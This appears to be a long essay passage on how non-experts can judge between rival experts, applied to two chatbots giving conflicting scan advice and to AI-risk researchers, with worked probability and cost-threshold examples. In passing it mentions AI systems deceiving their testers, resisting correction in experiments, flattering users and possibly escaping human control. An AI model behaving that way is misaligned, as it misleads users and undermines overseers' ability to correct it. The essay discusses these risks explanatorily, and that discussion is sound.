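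A non-expert can find some interests within minutes. Many journals make authors declare their funding and competing interests, usually at the end of the paper. Koch and Posztos, for instance, declare that they have no competing interests and received no specific grant. A company's filing before a stock sale has to list its largest shareholders and its top executives' pay. Foundations often publish their grants, and American tax records show many of the rest. Speaking fees and ordinary employees' shareholdings are harder to find, so a commentator who volunteers this information is easier to judge.

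A user can read what a chatbot's maker has published about its rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of how they shape political answers, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a slant came from the training, the hidden instructions or a filter. A user can still see the slant by asking the same question in the ways two different people would.

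## The objection that only experts can apply these criteria

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them. But he denies that the criteria can help someone who has no idea whom to trust, or who trusts the wrong people. If he is right, much of the advice so far is useful only to readers who already have a good idea whom to trust.

### Levy's argument

Levy's argument has five steps:

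1. A criterion helps a novice only if she can tell which expert meets it better.
2. In a dispute that lasts, both sides seem to meet the criteria, and it takes expertise to tell which side really does.
3. Experts are unreliable when they judge questions outside their own field.
4. A novice who decides between rival experts is also judging a question outside her competence, so she is at least as unreliable.
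5. The criteria can therefore extend a person's trust from old sources to new ones, but they can't create good trust where she has none.

The criterion of agreement illustrates why he believes the second step. Agreement among experts counts for less if they merely follow each other, but scientists have to rely on each other to do their work. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and she would be right to doubt a hypothesis that conflicted with it. The healthy amount of deference varies by field, so a novice would need to know a field well to judge that its members defer too much.

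Experts can disagree even about past outcomes. One study linked the recession that began in 2008 to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while another found that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. If experts can't agree on how many deaths a recession caused, a novice can't score the people who predicted the number.

The third step rests on what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls *epistemic trespassing*. An expert on how viruses evolve trespasses if he concludes from his own reading of the evidence that lockdowns did more harm than good, but not if he reports what specialists in that question have found. Levy allows that outsiders are sometimes right, for instance when a whole field is corrupt, but thinks that knowing someone reached a conclusion by trespassing is normally a reason to doubt it.

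Novices may not even be able to recognize a trespasser, meaning an expert who makes judgments outside their field. The philosopher Johnny Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. But climate science draws heavily on physics, so knowing that Happer is a physicist is not enough to tell whether he is trespassing.

A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader choose experts the same way. Both notice an expert's title and university, and both trust their outlet to have chosen well, yet they may end up with opposite beliefs about the climate. Levy advises people to "trust well", but admits this may not be very useful.

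He also explains why the criteria seem to work in everyday life. If anyone can see who was right, the dispute soon ends. The disputes that remain are mostly those in which the criteria don't help because, as he puts it, "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

### Fields where only experts can recognize experts

Nguyen raises a more limited version of this worry in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A *cognitive island* is a field in which you must already be an expert to evaluate other experts. A field is an island only if novices have no test of their own for it and no other field they can test depends on it. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics isn't one either, because although novices can't check its results, nuclear engineers rely on them, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen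 thinks morality and art are the fields most likely to be islands.

On an island, a person's mistaken opinions can lead her to choose bad experts, who then strengthen those opinions. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Suppose the voter has a vague feeling that dangerous AI is science fiction. He will probably find the skeptical researcher more sensible, read more of that researcher's work, and find the worried researcher even less credible next time. A voter who starts with a vague dread of AI could just as easily grow more convinced by the worried researcher.

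Nguyen's two conditions show how far Levy's objection applies to different claims about AI:

| Claim | Can a novice see whether it is right? | Does a field with visible results depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| This spreadsheet formula works | Yes, at once | No need |
| A patient with these symptoms needs no scan | Sometimes, later | Yes, medicine |
| AI systems will pass a certain test next year | Yes, next year | Yes, the AI industry |
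| Current AI systems sometimes deceive their testers | Rarely | Partly, since companies use such findings when they build products |
| AI will cause a catastrophe within thirty years | Only if it happens | No |

Only the last claim is almost entirely cut off from what non-experts can check. The woman with the pain in her side can't check medical advice herself, but she has seen infections clear up and broken bones heal after doctors treated them. That gives her good reason to trust medicine, and so to trust doctors' judgments of a chatbot.

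### Novices who misjudge themselves

Brennan worries that novices misjudge their own ability to judge. He argues that people with mistaken opinions need the criteria most but are least likely to use them correctly, because they lack the necessary knowledge and resist correction. He suggests that novices should assess themselves the way they assess experts. In a later exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he agreed with two critics that even his cautious optimism had been excessive.

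Some experiments support both the worry and the remedy. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports that participants did not give economists' opinions more weight than the public's. But after the researchers undermined their illusion of knowledge, participants responded more to the economists than to the public, even when the illusion concerned an unrelated topic.

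The voter could try something similar by writing down, step by step, how an AI system might escape human control and what would stop it. He would probably find gaps in his account within minutes. That might make him more willing to listen to researchers, but he still would not know which one to believe.

### Does a novice need to be certain?

A novice only needs a reason to lean toward one expert. Levy's argument would be decisive if the novice had to establish which expert was right. Levy grants that extending trust adds some value and that trust in experts is not groundless, but he denies that the criteria can show that one novice trusts well and another badly.

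The criteria may help much less in disputes that last. Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes, the number of experts on each side points so clearly to the right answer that the dispute ends. In the other 40, it points to the right side 22 times and to the wrong side 18 times. This sign is right in 82% of all the disputes but in only 55% of those that last, so a novice who relied on the 82% figure in a lasting dispute would be badly overconfident.

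She would still do slightly better than guessing. If she had five independent signs, each right 55% of the time, and followed the majority, she would be right about 59% of the time. This gain would shrink if the signs tended to be wrong at the same time, and she could do worse than guessing if one side had faked them. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research on real but rare causes of lung cancer, so its funding did not look obviously corrupt.

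The comparison with trespassing is also weaker than it seems, because a novice can ask easier questions than the virus specialist who trespasses by asking whether lockdowns worked. The novice can ask which of two people has more often been right, or whether one misquoted the other. Levy himself says in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the chooser can build on what both sides accept.

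He would reply that it takes expertise to know whether a past success is relevant to the present question. Sometimes it does, but the voter doesn't need to know computer science to see that predicting AI test scores is different from predicting whether people could control a powerful AI system.

### Novices differ

Levy thinks most people already use the criteria about as well as anyone could expect. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo 2023) gives evidence for and against this. It relies on a review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who found that people generally consider whether a source had access to the facts, has been right before, has the majority on its side and has a reason to be careful. These criteria are close to Goldman's, so Levy seems right that people do not need philosophers to tell them about them.

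But some novices judge much better than others. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo distinguish misjudging the content of a message from misjudging its source. Someone with little schooling may be unable to follow an argument and still be good at judging who is trustworthy. Another person may understand the argument but dismiss the speaker because he hates the speaker's political party. This second person's problem is hostility rather than a lack of expertise, so he could in principle do better.

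A list of criteria may not help him, though, since he would apply it with the same hostility. Hearing the argument without knowing who made it might help more. Nobody has yet studied systematically how novices choose experts, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out, so it is unclear how much their choices could improve.

### Would people already have used a good criterion?

Levy's claim that people would already have used a useful criterion fits disputes in which the evidence has been available for years, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. It fits AI less well, because companies release new systems every month and testers publish new results, which nobody could have used before they were published.

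People also leave good evidence unused. Most users never look up their chatbot's test scores, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback kept following an AI that had been wrong every time.

Levy uses a chatbot as his example of a claim that anyone can check. He writes that he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can easily see whether ChatGPT is working, because a broken one produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That test is far too easy, since a chatbot that confidently recommends the wrong scan would pass it. Users have better tests, such as whether a repair worked or a tax form came back with errors. *Psychology of advisor choice* cites several studies showing that people with objective feedback can learn which advisers to trust. People who learn this way are doing more than extending trust they already had.

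A settled dispute can still help a novice decide whom to defer to. In 2022, forecasters disagreed about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the Math Olympiad. That dispute ended once an AI did, as Levy would expect. But many of the same people now disagree about other questions, and a novice can take their old forecasts into account. Those forecasts are more useful the more the new question resembles the old one.

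None of this helps much in judging claims about AI catastrophe. The voter can't test such claims on a small scale, and no earlier dispute about an AI catastrophe has been visibly settled. Levy's objection is nearly right here. The voter can use the criteria to rule out a few careless commentators, but they give him little help in choosing between the careful ones.

### Membership first, then agreement

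Grundmann is almost as pessimistic as Levy about most of Goldman's criteria. But under his proposal, novices would first find out who belongs to the relevant scientific community, then believe what most of its members agree on.

He tests the rule on a German dispute about nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. The legal limit was 40 micrograms per cubic meter, and in 2018 Germans were discussing bans on diesel cars in cities. The German Society for Pneumology, drawing on 400 papers, argued that even levels below the limit harmed old and ill people. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler replied in a paper that 113 others, mostly doctors, also signed. Köhler argued that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers would die within months, because they inhale far more.

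In January 2019, Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on television. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann was awkward and cited numbers and many studies. Both were professors, and viewers did not know whom to believe. Grundmann points out that Wikipedia would have helped them. Wichmann researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field shared his view. Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched the subject.

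The case shows why the first step matters, since someone who only counted doctors might have been impressed by Köhler's 113 signatures. But Grundmann acknowledges that the rule works only for people who already trust science. A viewer who thought the researchers had shut out their critics would not have changed his mind after reading Wikipedia. Grundmann and Levy hardly disagree on this point.

### Does AI risk research qualify?

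Grundmann's rule applies only to a science that works properly. Its members must be trained or talented and must compete openly, and the field must be open to every position. It must also reward rigor, pursue truth independently of outside interests, and treat agreement among independent judges as the final standard. If novices discover that a field fails one of these conditions, they should stop treating its members as experts. Grundmann's examples of such failures include physics in Nazi Germany and Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine that replaced genetics.

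AI risk research is nothing like those cases. Worried and skeptical researchers publish freely and attack each other's arguments, and both groups include winners of the Turing Award. But it meets several of the standards only in part:

- **Membership.** Several fields study parts of the question, and which of them the voter counts can decide the answer, as in Habryka's example of the theologians.
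- **Open competition.** AI companies hold much of the best evidence. Outsiders can't challenge METR's reading of the data that Anthropic removed from its report.
- **Independence.** Many researchers work for AI companies, and many others depend on funders who already think the danger is serious.
- **Agreement.** Researchers' estimates of the overall risk range from almost nothing to almost certainty.

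The lack of agreement matters most, because the second step gives no answer without agreement. The rule does work for narrower claims, such as the International AI Safety Report's finding that the AI systems of early 2025 could not escape human control.

Elizabeth Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment when scientists have not reached a consensus. The voter can suspend judgment about the exact risk, but he still has to vote. The philosopher and journalist Vanessa Schipani offers him more useful guidance. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise* (2026) explains her view that people can reasonably trust science used for policy without a consensus. Scientists must respond to new evidence and consider alternatives, and politicians must respond to public values and justify their value choices.

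This separates the size of the risk from how much risk is acceptable, two questions that debates about AI tend to mix. Even if both researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, they could disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify it. The voter is a novice about the size of the risk, but he can judge for himself how much risk he is willing to accept.

### Making trustworthy sources easier to find

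Because Levy doubts that novices can choose better, he wants to improve what they choose from. He compares their problem to the one buyers faced as societies grew large and anonymous, when they could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Governments responded by passing laws, and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar arrangements for information that would bring reliable news sources to more people, make real experts easier to tell from charlatans, and have widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He warns that this could give governments or companies too much power. It would also take years, so it would not help someone who has to decide this week.

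Some recent proposals would do this for AI systems. In Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, most of the suggestions are for developers and regulators, but several would change what a novice can check:

| Proposal | What it could do for a novice |
|---|---|
| Secure credentials that state a system's developer and version | Show whether the system she is using is the one that testers scored |
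| Competence thresholds for fields such as medicine, set with public participation | Spare her from comparing scores |
| Public logs of corrections and major updates | Give her a record of mistakes she could not have spotted |
| Answers that state when they would no longer hold | Let her compare those conditions with her own situation |

The last proposal would probably help the woman most. If a chatbot told her that a fever or having only one kidney would change its advice, she would need no medical knowledge to check whether either applied to her. She can already ask a chatbot which conditions would change its advice, although it may leave out the one that matters.

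Marchal and colleagues work for Google, which sells AI systems, so it counts in their favor that they want outsiders to help set the thresholds. They also admit that the reasoning a model displays may not show how it reached its answer. They suggest that a third AI system could settle disagreements between two others, but this would work only to the extent that the third system did not share the other two's mistakes.

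### Borrowing a journalist's contacts

Journalists choose between experts as part of their job, usually without being experts themselves. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time 2025), a Reuters Institute paper, collects advice on how they can do it well. The science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt can't tell which of ten virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom their colleagues respect, ask them all about a claim one of them has made, and keep calling people until he hears nothing new. The media scholar Zvi Reich recommends that reporters build a "shadow board" of specialists who cover every field they write about.

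Reich's advice suits AI risk because no single specialist knows all of it. The voter can't call ten researchers, but he can prefer articles whose writers did. He can see whether a reporter asked people from more than one field and from outside the company or institute that made the claim. He is then extending his trust to the journalist, as Levy would say, but he can check a journalist's sourcing far more easily than a researcher's estimate.

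Some of the advice works without any contacts. In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not get the drug AZT, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. Such papers did exist, but the sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and that hardly anyone was still writing them. The voter can also check the dates of the AI research each side cites. Dates matter even more in AI, where a two-year-old finding may describe systems that nobody uses any longer.

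The political philosopher Alfred Moore told Time that there are "no shortcuts", and that journalists can't avoid judging the quality of their sources. But newsrooms could make that judgment easier for everyone else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked thousands of expert predictions over about two decades and found that the more famous experts were less accurate. Time suggests that newsrooms ask experts to give their predictions as percentages and track how accurate they are. A newspaper that did this for the people it quotes about AI would save the voter weeks of work, though mostly on questions that are settled within a few years.

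## Two choices worked through

Until newsrooms keep such records, people have to judge their sources themselves, and surveys suggest that few put much effort into this. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots. Many of them seem to have chosen theirs for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### What people go by now

In May 2026, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission surveyed 1,079 people who had recently used generative AI. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026) reports that 47.2% chose their main service because its functions suited them, while 25.1% had stayed with their first one out of habit. Among people on free plans, 76.7% said they would switch to another free service if the quality of their current one fell. But they would have to notice the decline, which is hard without feedback on the service's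 answers.

A person's first chatbot may also shape their later opinions of chatbots. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly heavy users from technology forums. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it after another chatbot rated it 2.82. Habit may explain part of the gap, but some people in the second group probably already preferred another chatbot.

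*Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026) describes an Inflection AI survey of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week. They had used about four different chatbots on average, so many could compare answers if they wanted to. But Kaye puts 23% of them in a group that uses whatever free tool is in front of them (*Five kinds of AI assistant chatbot users, and the emerging chatbot roles*).

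People also trust the AI systems they already use. Profound's *Platform choice, privacy, and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market* reports that Claude beat ChatGPT and Gemini in comparisons of trustworthiness, but people who didn't use Claude rated it much lower than its users did. Someone who distrusts a chatbot tends to stop using it, so its remaining users' trust is weak evidence that it is accurate.

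Many people act on a chatbot's answers without checking them. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults, 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication in the past week, and only 15% always checked AI answers against another source (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). A third said they were likely to ask an AI which candidate best matched their views.

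In the same poll, 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, while 34% did not trust the chief executives of AI companies at all. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that people trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety and that one in five trusted nobody. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarized issue.

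These surveys show which kinds of people the public trusts, but not how anyone chooses between two people of the same kind. The voter is choosing between two university professors, so trusting university researchers doesn't help him.

### Two chatbots and a pain in the side

The woman's first chatbot advised against a scan, and the second recommended a CT scan. Before choosing between them, she should check that both are answering the same question, because "Do I need a scan?" could mean a CT scan today, an ultrasound this week, or a scan only if the pain continues. She can open a new chat with each and ask, in the same words, whether she should have a CT scan today, an ultrasound, or no scan unless something changes.

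She should describe her whole situation, including the boxes she lifted yesterday and the scan she had last month, but leave out her theory about a pulled muscle. This may end the disagreement.

If it isn't, she can look for the parts of each answer she can check. She can ask each chatbot what it has assumed about her and which facts would change its advice. If either names a danger sign she has, such as a fever, she should stop comparing answers and get medical help. Suppose she has no danger signs, both chatbots have her facts right, and they still disagree.

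She then searches for tests of chatbots on her kind of question and finds the one on renal colic, in which Gemini beat its two rivals by 19 questions to 12. Suppose her first chatbot is Gemini and her second is one of those rivals. The researchers tested older versions, and luck may have widened a gap of only seven questions. So she assumes that today's versions are more accurate and closer together, and estimates that the first is right 80% of the time and the second 70%, whichever answer is true.

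Chatbots share many mistakes, which makes it safer to side with the better one when two disagree. If the two chatbots' mistakes were independent, then out of 100 such questions, only the first would be right on 24 and only the second on 14, which favors the first by about 1.7 to 1. If both are wrong on 13 questions instead of 6, only the first is right on 17 and only the second on 7, which favors the first by about 2.4 to 1. (This second case corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4, close to the average in Kohli's panel of nine models.) The ratio is higher because the worse chatbot usually fails too when the better one does. Shared mistakes also make agreement between the chatbots less informative.

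Finally, she opens the pages that the chatbots cite. The second chatbot's page recommends a CT scan only for patients with a fever. She assumes that a chatbot would cite a page that doesn't fit her case 10% of the time if she needed the scan and 30% of the time if she didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third. The first chatbot's page fits her case. But the chatbot probably took its answer from that page, and she has already counted the answer, so she gives the page a ratio of only 0.8.

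If she started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, that she needs a scan now, her odds become:

1 × (7 ÷ 17) × (1 ÷ 3) × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

This is a probability of about 10%. All the ratios are guesses, so she should check how much the result changes with other reasonable values. If the chatbots' mistakes were independent and the badly chosen page had a ratio of only one half, she would end at about 19%. If she kept her original ratios but started at 30%, she would end at about 5%. An hour's work has taken her from having no idea whether she needs a scan to thinking there is perhaps a 5% to 20% chance that she does.

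### Two researchers and a vote

The voter can follow the same steps. He starts by finding out what each researcher means by "catastrophe". Suppose both mean an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within thirty years, so the worried researcher's estimate of one in five does conflict with the skeptic's one in a thousand.

He then splits the dispute into the three steps he used earlier and looks for each researcher's view of each step. Suppose he finds these:

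| | Worried researcher | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe | 90% | 50% |
| Such systems then act against human interests | 45% | 4% |
| People then fail to stop them | 50% | 5% |
| All three | about 20% | 0.1% |

He will learn a good deal about the first step over the next few years, since testers often publish new scores. But the researchers disagree much less about that step than about the other two. If the skeptic accepted the worried researcher's figure of 90% for that step, his total would rise only from 0.1% to 0.18%.

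Experiments on current systems give some evidence about the second step, for example by showing whether a model resists correction in a test. But the researchers will disagree on how much this reveals about far more capable systems. Nobody can observe the third step until such systems exist.

This limits what he can learn from track records. Suppose the worried researcher has predicted AI progress more accurately, by a ratio of 3 to 1 on questions about the first step. Most of the researchers' disagreement is about the other two steps, so he might count this as a ratio of only 1.2 to 1 in favor of her overall estimate.

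Next the voter looks at other people's estimates. In the surveys and the 2022 tournament, the typical ones ran from 0.38% to 10%, depending on who answered and what counted as a bad outcome. The worried researcher's figure is above this range and the skeptic's is below it, so the voter should take seriously the possibility that neither is right. He gives half his confidence to a middle view, which he puts at 3%, and splits the rest equally between the two researchers. He doesn't count each researcher's supporters, because their opinions are unlikely to be independent.

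Checking the sources gives the voter one more piece of evidence. Suppose that in a debate the skeptic cited the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk and left out the experts' higher one. The voter counts this as a ratio of 1.25 in the worried researcher's favor. The researchers' credentials don't favor either one, and neither do their interests if these bias them about equally in opposite directions.

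The two ratios multiply to 1.5. The table shows how his overall estimate changes, leaving his confidence in the middle view at half:

| Stage | Confidence in skeptic (0.1%) | In middle view (3%) | In worried researcher (20%) | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before he looks anything up | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| After the surveys | 25% | 50% | 25% | 6.5% |
| After records and sources | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |
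| If records and sources had favored the skeptic equally | 30% | 50% | 20% | 5.5% |

Reading the records and checking the sources might take him several weekends, and it moves his estimate by one percentage point. His estimate depends much more on his initial confidence in the worried researcher, which accounts for 6 of the 7.5 points. If he gave her 5% and the skeptic 45%, he would end at about 2.5%. He can't use Goldman's criteria to determine which starting point is right, so a fair-minded voter could reasonably end anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

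### Acting without knowing who is right

Neither the woman nor the voter has found out which source is right, but they may not need to. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. If the chance of the loss is 10%, the expected loss is 10, the same as the cost of the precaution, so the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is higher than that. Someone who is sure the chance is above 10% doesn't need to know whether it is 15% or 60%.

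Many precautions only sometimes work. If a precaution costs C and prevents a fraction r of cases of a loss L, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above:

C ÷ (r × L)

The woman could assume that a doctor's visit costs her $100, counting the fee and her time, and that she would pay $5,000 to avoid the harm of leaving a serious problem untreated. If the doctor would certainly spot the problem, the visit is worth it when the chance that she needs a scan is above 2%. If the doctor would spot it only half the time, the threshold is 4%. Going straight for a CT scan might cost $1,000, counting the radiation, which raises the threshold to 20%.

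Her range of 5% to 20% lies between the two thresholds, so she should see a doctor and should not arrange the scan herself. This holds even if both chatbots still have reasonable arguments. If she would pay $20,000 to avoid the harm, the scan's threshold falls to 5% and the case for a scan becomes much stronger, but she should still begin with the doctor.

The voter can apply the same rule to a law that requires independent tests before companies release their most capable AI systems. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the law, and the law would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The threshold for supporting the law is a 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%, probability of catastrophe. The skeptic's estimate is below the threshold, but the voter's whole range is above it. Even if he ignored the middle view, he would support the law unless he was more than about 95% confident in the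 skeptic.

The candidate he is considering wants strict limits on AI development, which would cost more. If the limits cost 50 units and would prevent half of catastrophes, the threshold is 10%. That is at the top of his range, so, at least on these invented numbers, he has a reason to support required testing but little reason to support strict limits.

### Where the rule fails

People dispute the costs as well as the risk. If strict limits cost 20 units instead of 50, the threshold for them falls from 10% to 4%, and the voter would probably support them. The skeptic may reply that slower AI progress means later cures for diseases, which would raise the cost far above 50. The voter is a novice about this too, so he would need to choose between economists much as he chose between AI researchers, although economists at least have some evidence from earlier regulations.

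The rule also breaks down when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Suppose a stranger demands 1,000 units and warns that a disaster costing a trillion will happen if you refuse. Under the rule, you should pay if you think the chance that he is right is more than one in a billion. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so anyone could win your support by naming a large enough disaster. Typical survey estimates of AI risk are not that small. But people's answers about such risks can change enormously depending on how they are asked, so the voter should be wary of any argument that depends on the exact size of a very small number.

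Precautions can also carry risks. A CT scan may reveal something harmless that leads to more tests and perhaps an unnecessary operation. A testing law might slow careful companies while careless ones elsewhere take the lead. If the risk of catastrophe is 7.5% and the law prevents one catastrophe in ten, it lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If it also added one percentage point by helping careless developers, it would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. The voter should therefore ask supporters of a measure how it could backfire and opponents how large they think that effect is.

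A precaution is easiest to justify when it imposes little burden and people can undo it. The woman can cancel an appointment if the pain goes away, and a parliament can give a testing law an end date. The voter then risks less if he is wrong, and he will know more about the first of his three steps by the time the law comes up for renewal.

### What each criterion offers

This table shows what an ordinary user can learn from Goldman's five criteria in each choice. The times are rough guesses for someone with a phone and no training in the subject.

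| Criterion | Choice | Evidence a user can get | Effort | What most often misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Chatbots | Mistakes about her own situation; whether the cited pages fit her case | Minutes | Long, fluent answers |
| Arguments | Commentators | Where they disagree; whether they quote each other fairly | A few hours | Skill at debating |
| Agreement | Chatbots | A second chatbot's answer to the same question | Minutes | Mistakes that both make |
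| Agreement | Commentators | Surveys of researchers; the International AI Safety Report | An hour | The choice of whom to count |
| Outside appraisal | Chatbots | Reports by independent testers | An hour | Rankings based on users' votes |
| Outside appraisal | Commentators | Degrees, posts and prizes | Minutes | Prizes for work on a different question |
| Interests | Chatbots | Whether the answer changes when she names a rival company or hides her own opinion | Minutes | Flattery that feels like good advice |
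| Interests | Commentators | Funding statements, grant lists and company filings | An hour | Treating every interest as equally strong |
| Track record | Chatbots | Test scores on similar questions; her own log of answers she could check | An hour for scores, months for a log | Scores for another version or another way of asking |
| Track record | Commentators | Past predictions with dates and probabilities | Several weekends | One famous success; accuracy about test scores mistaken for accuracy about catastrophe |
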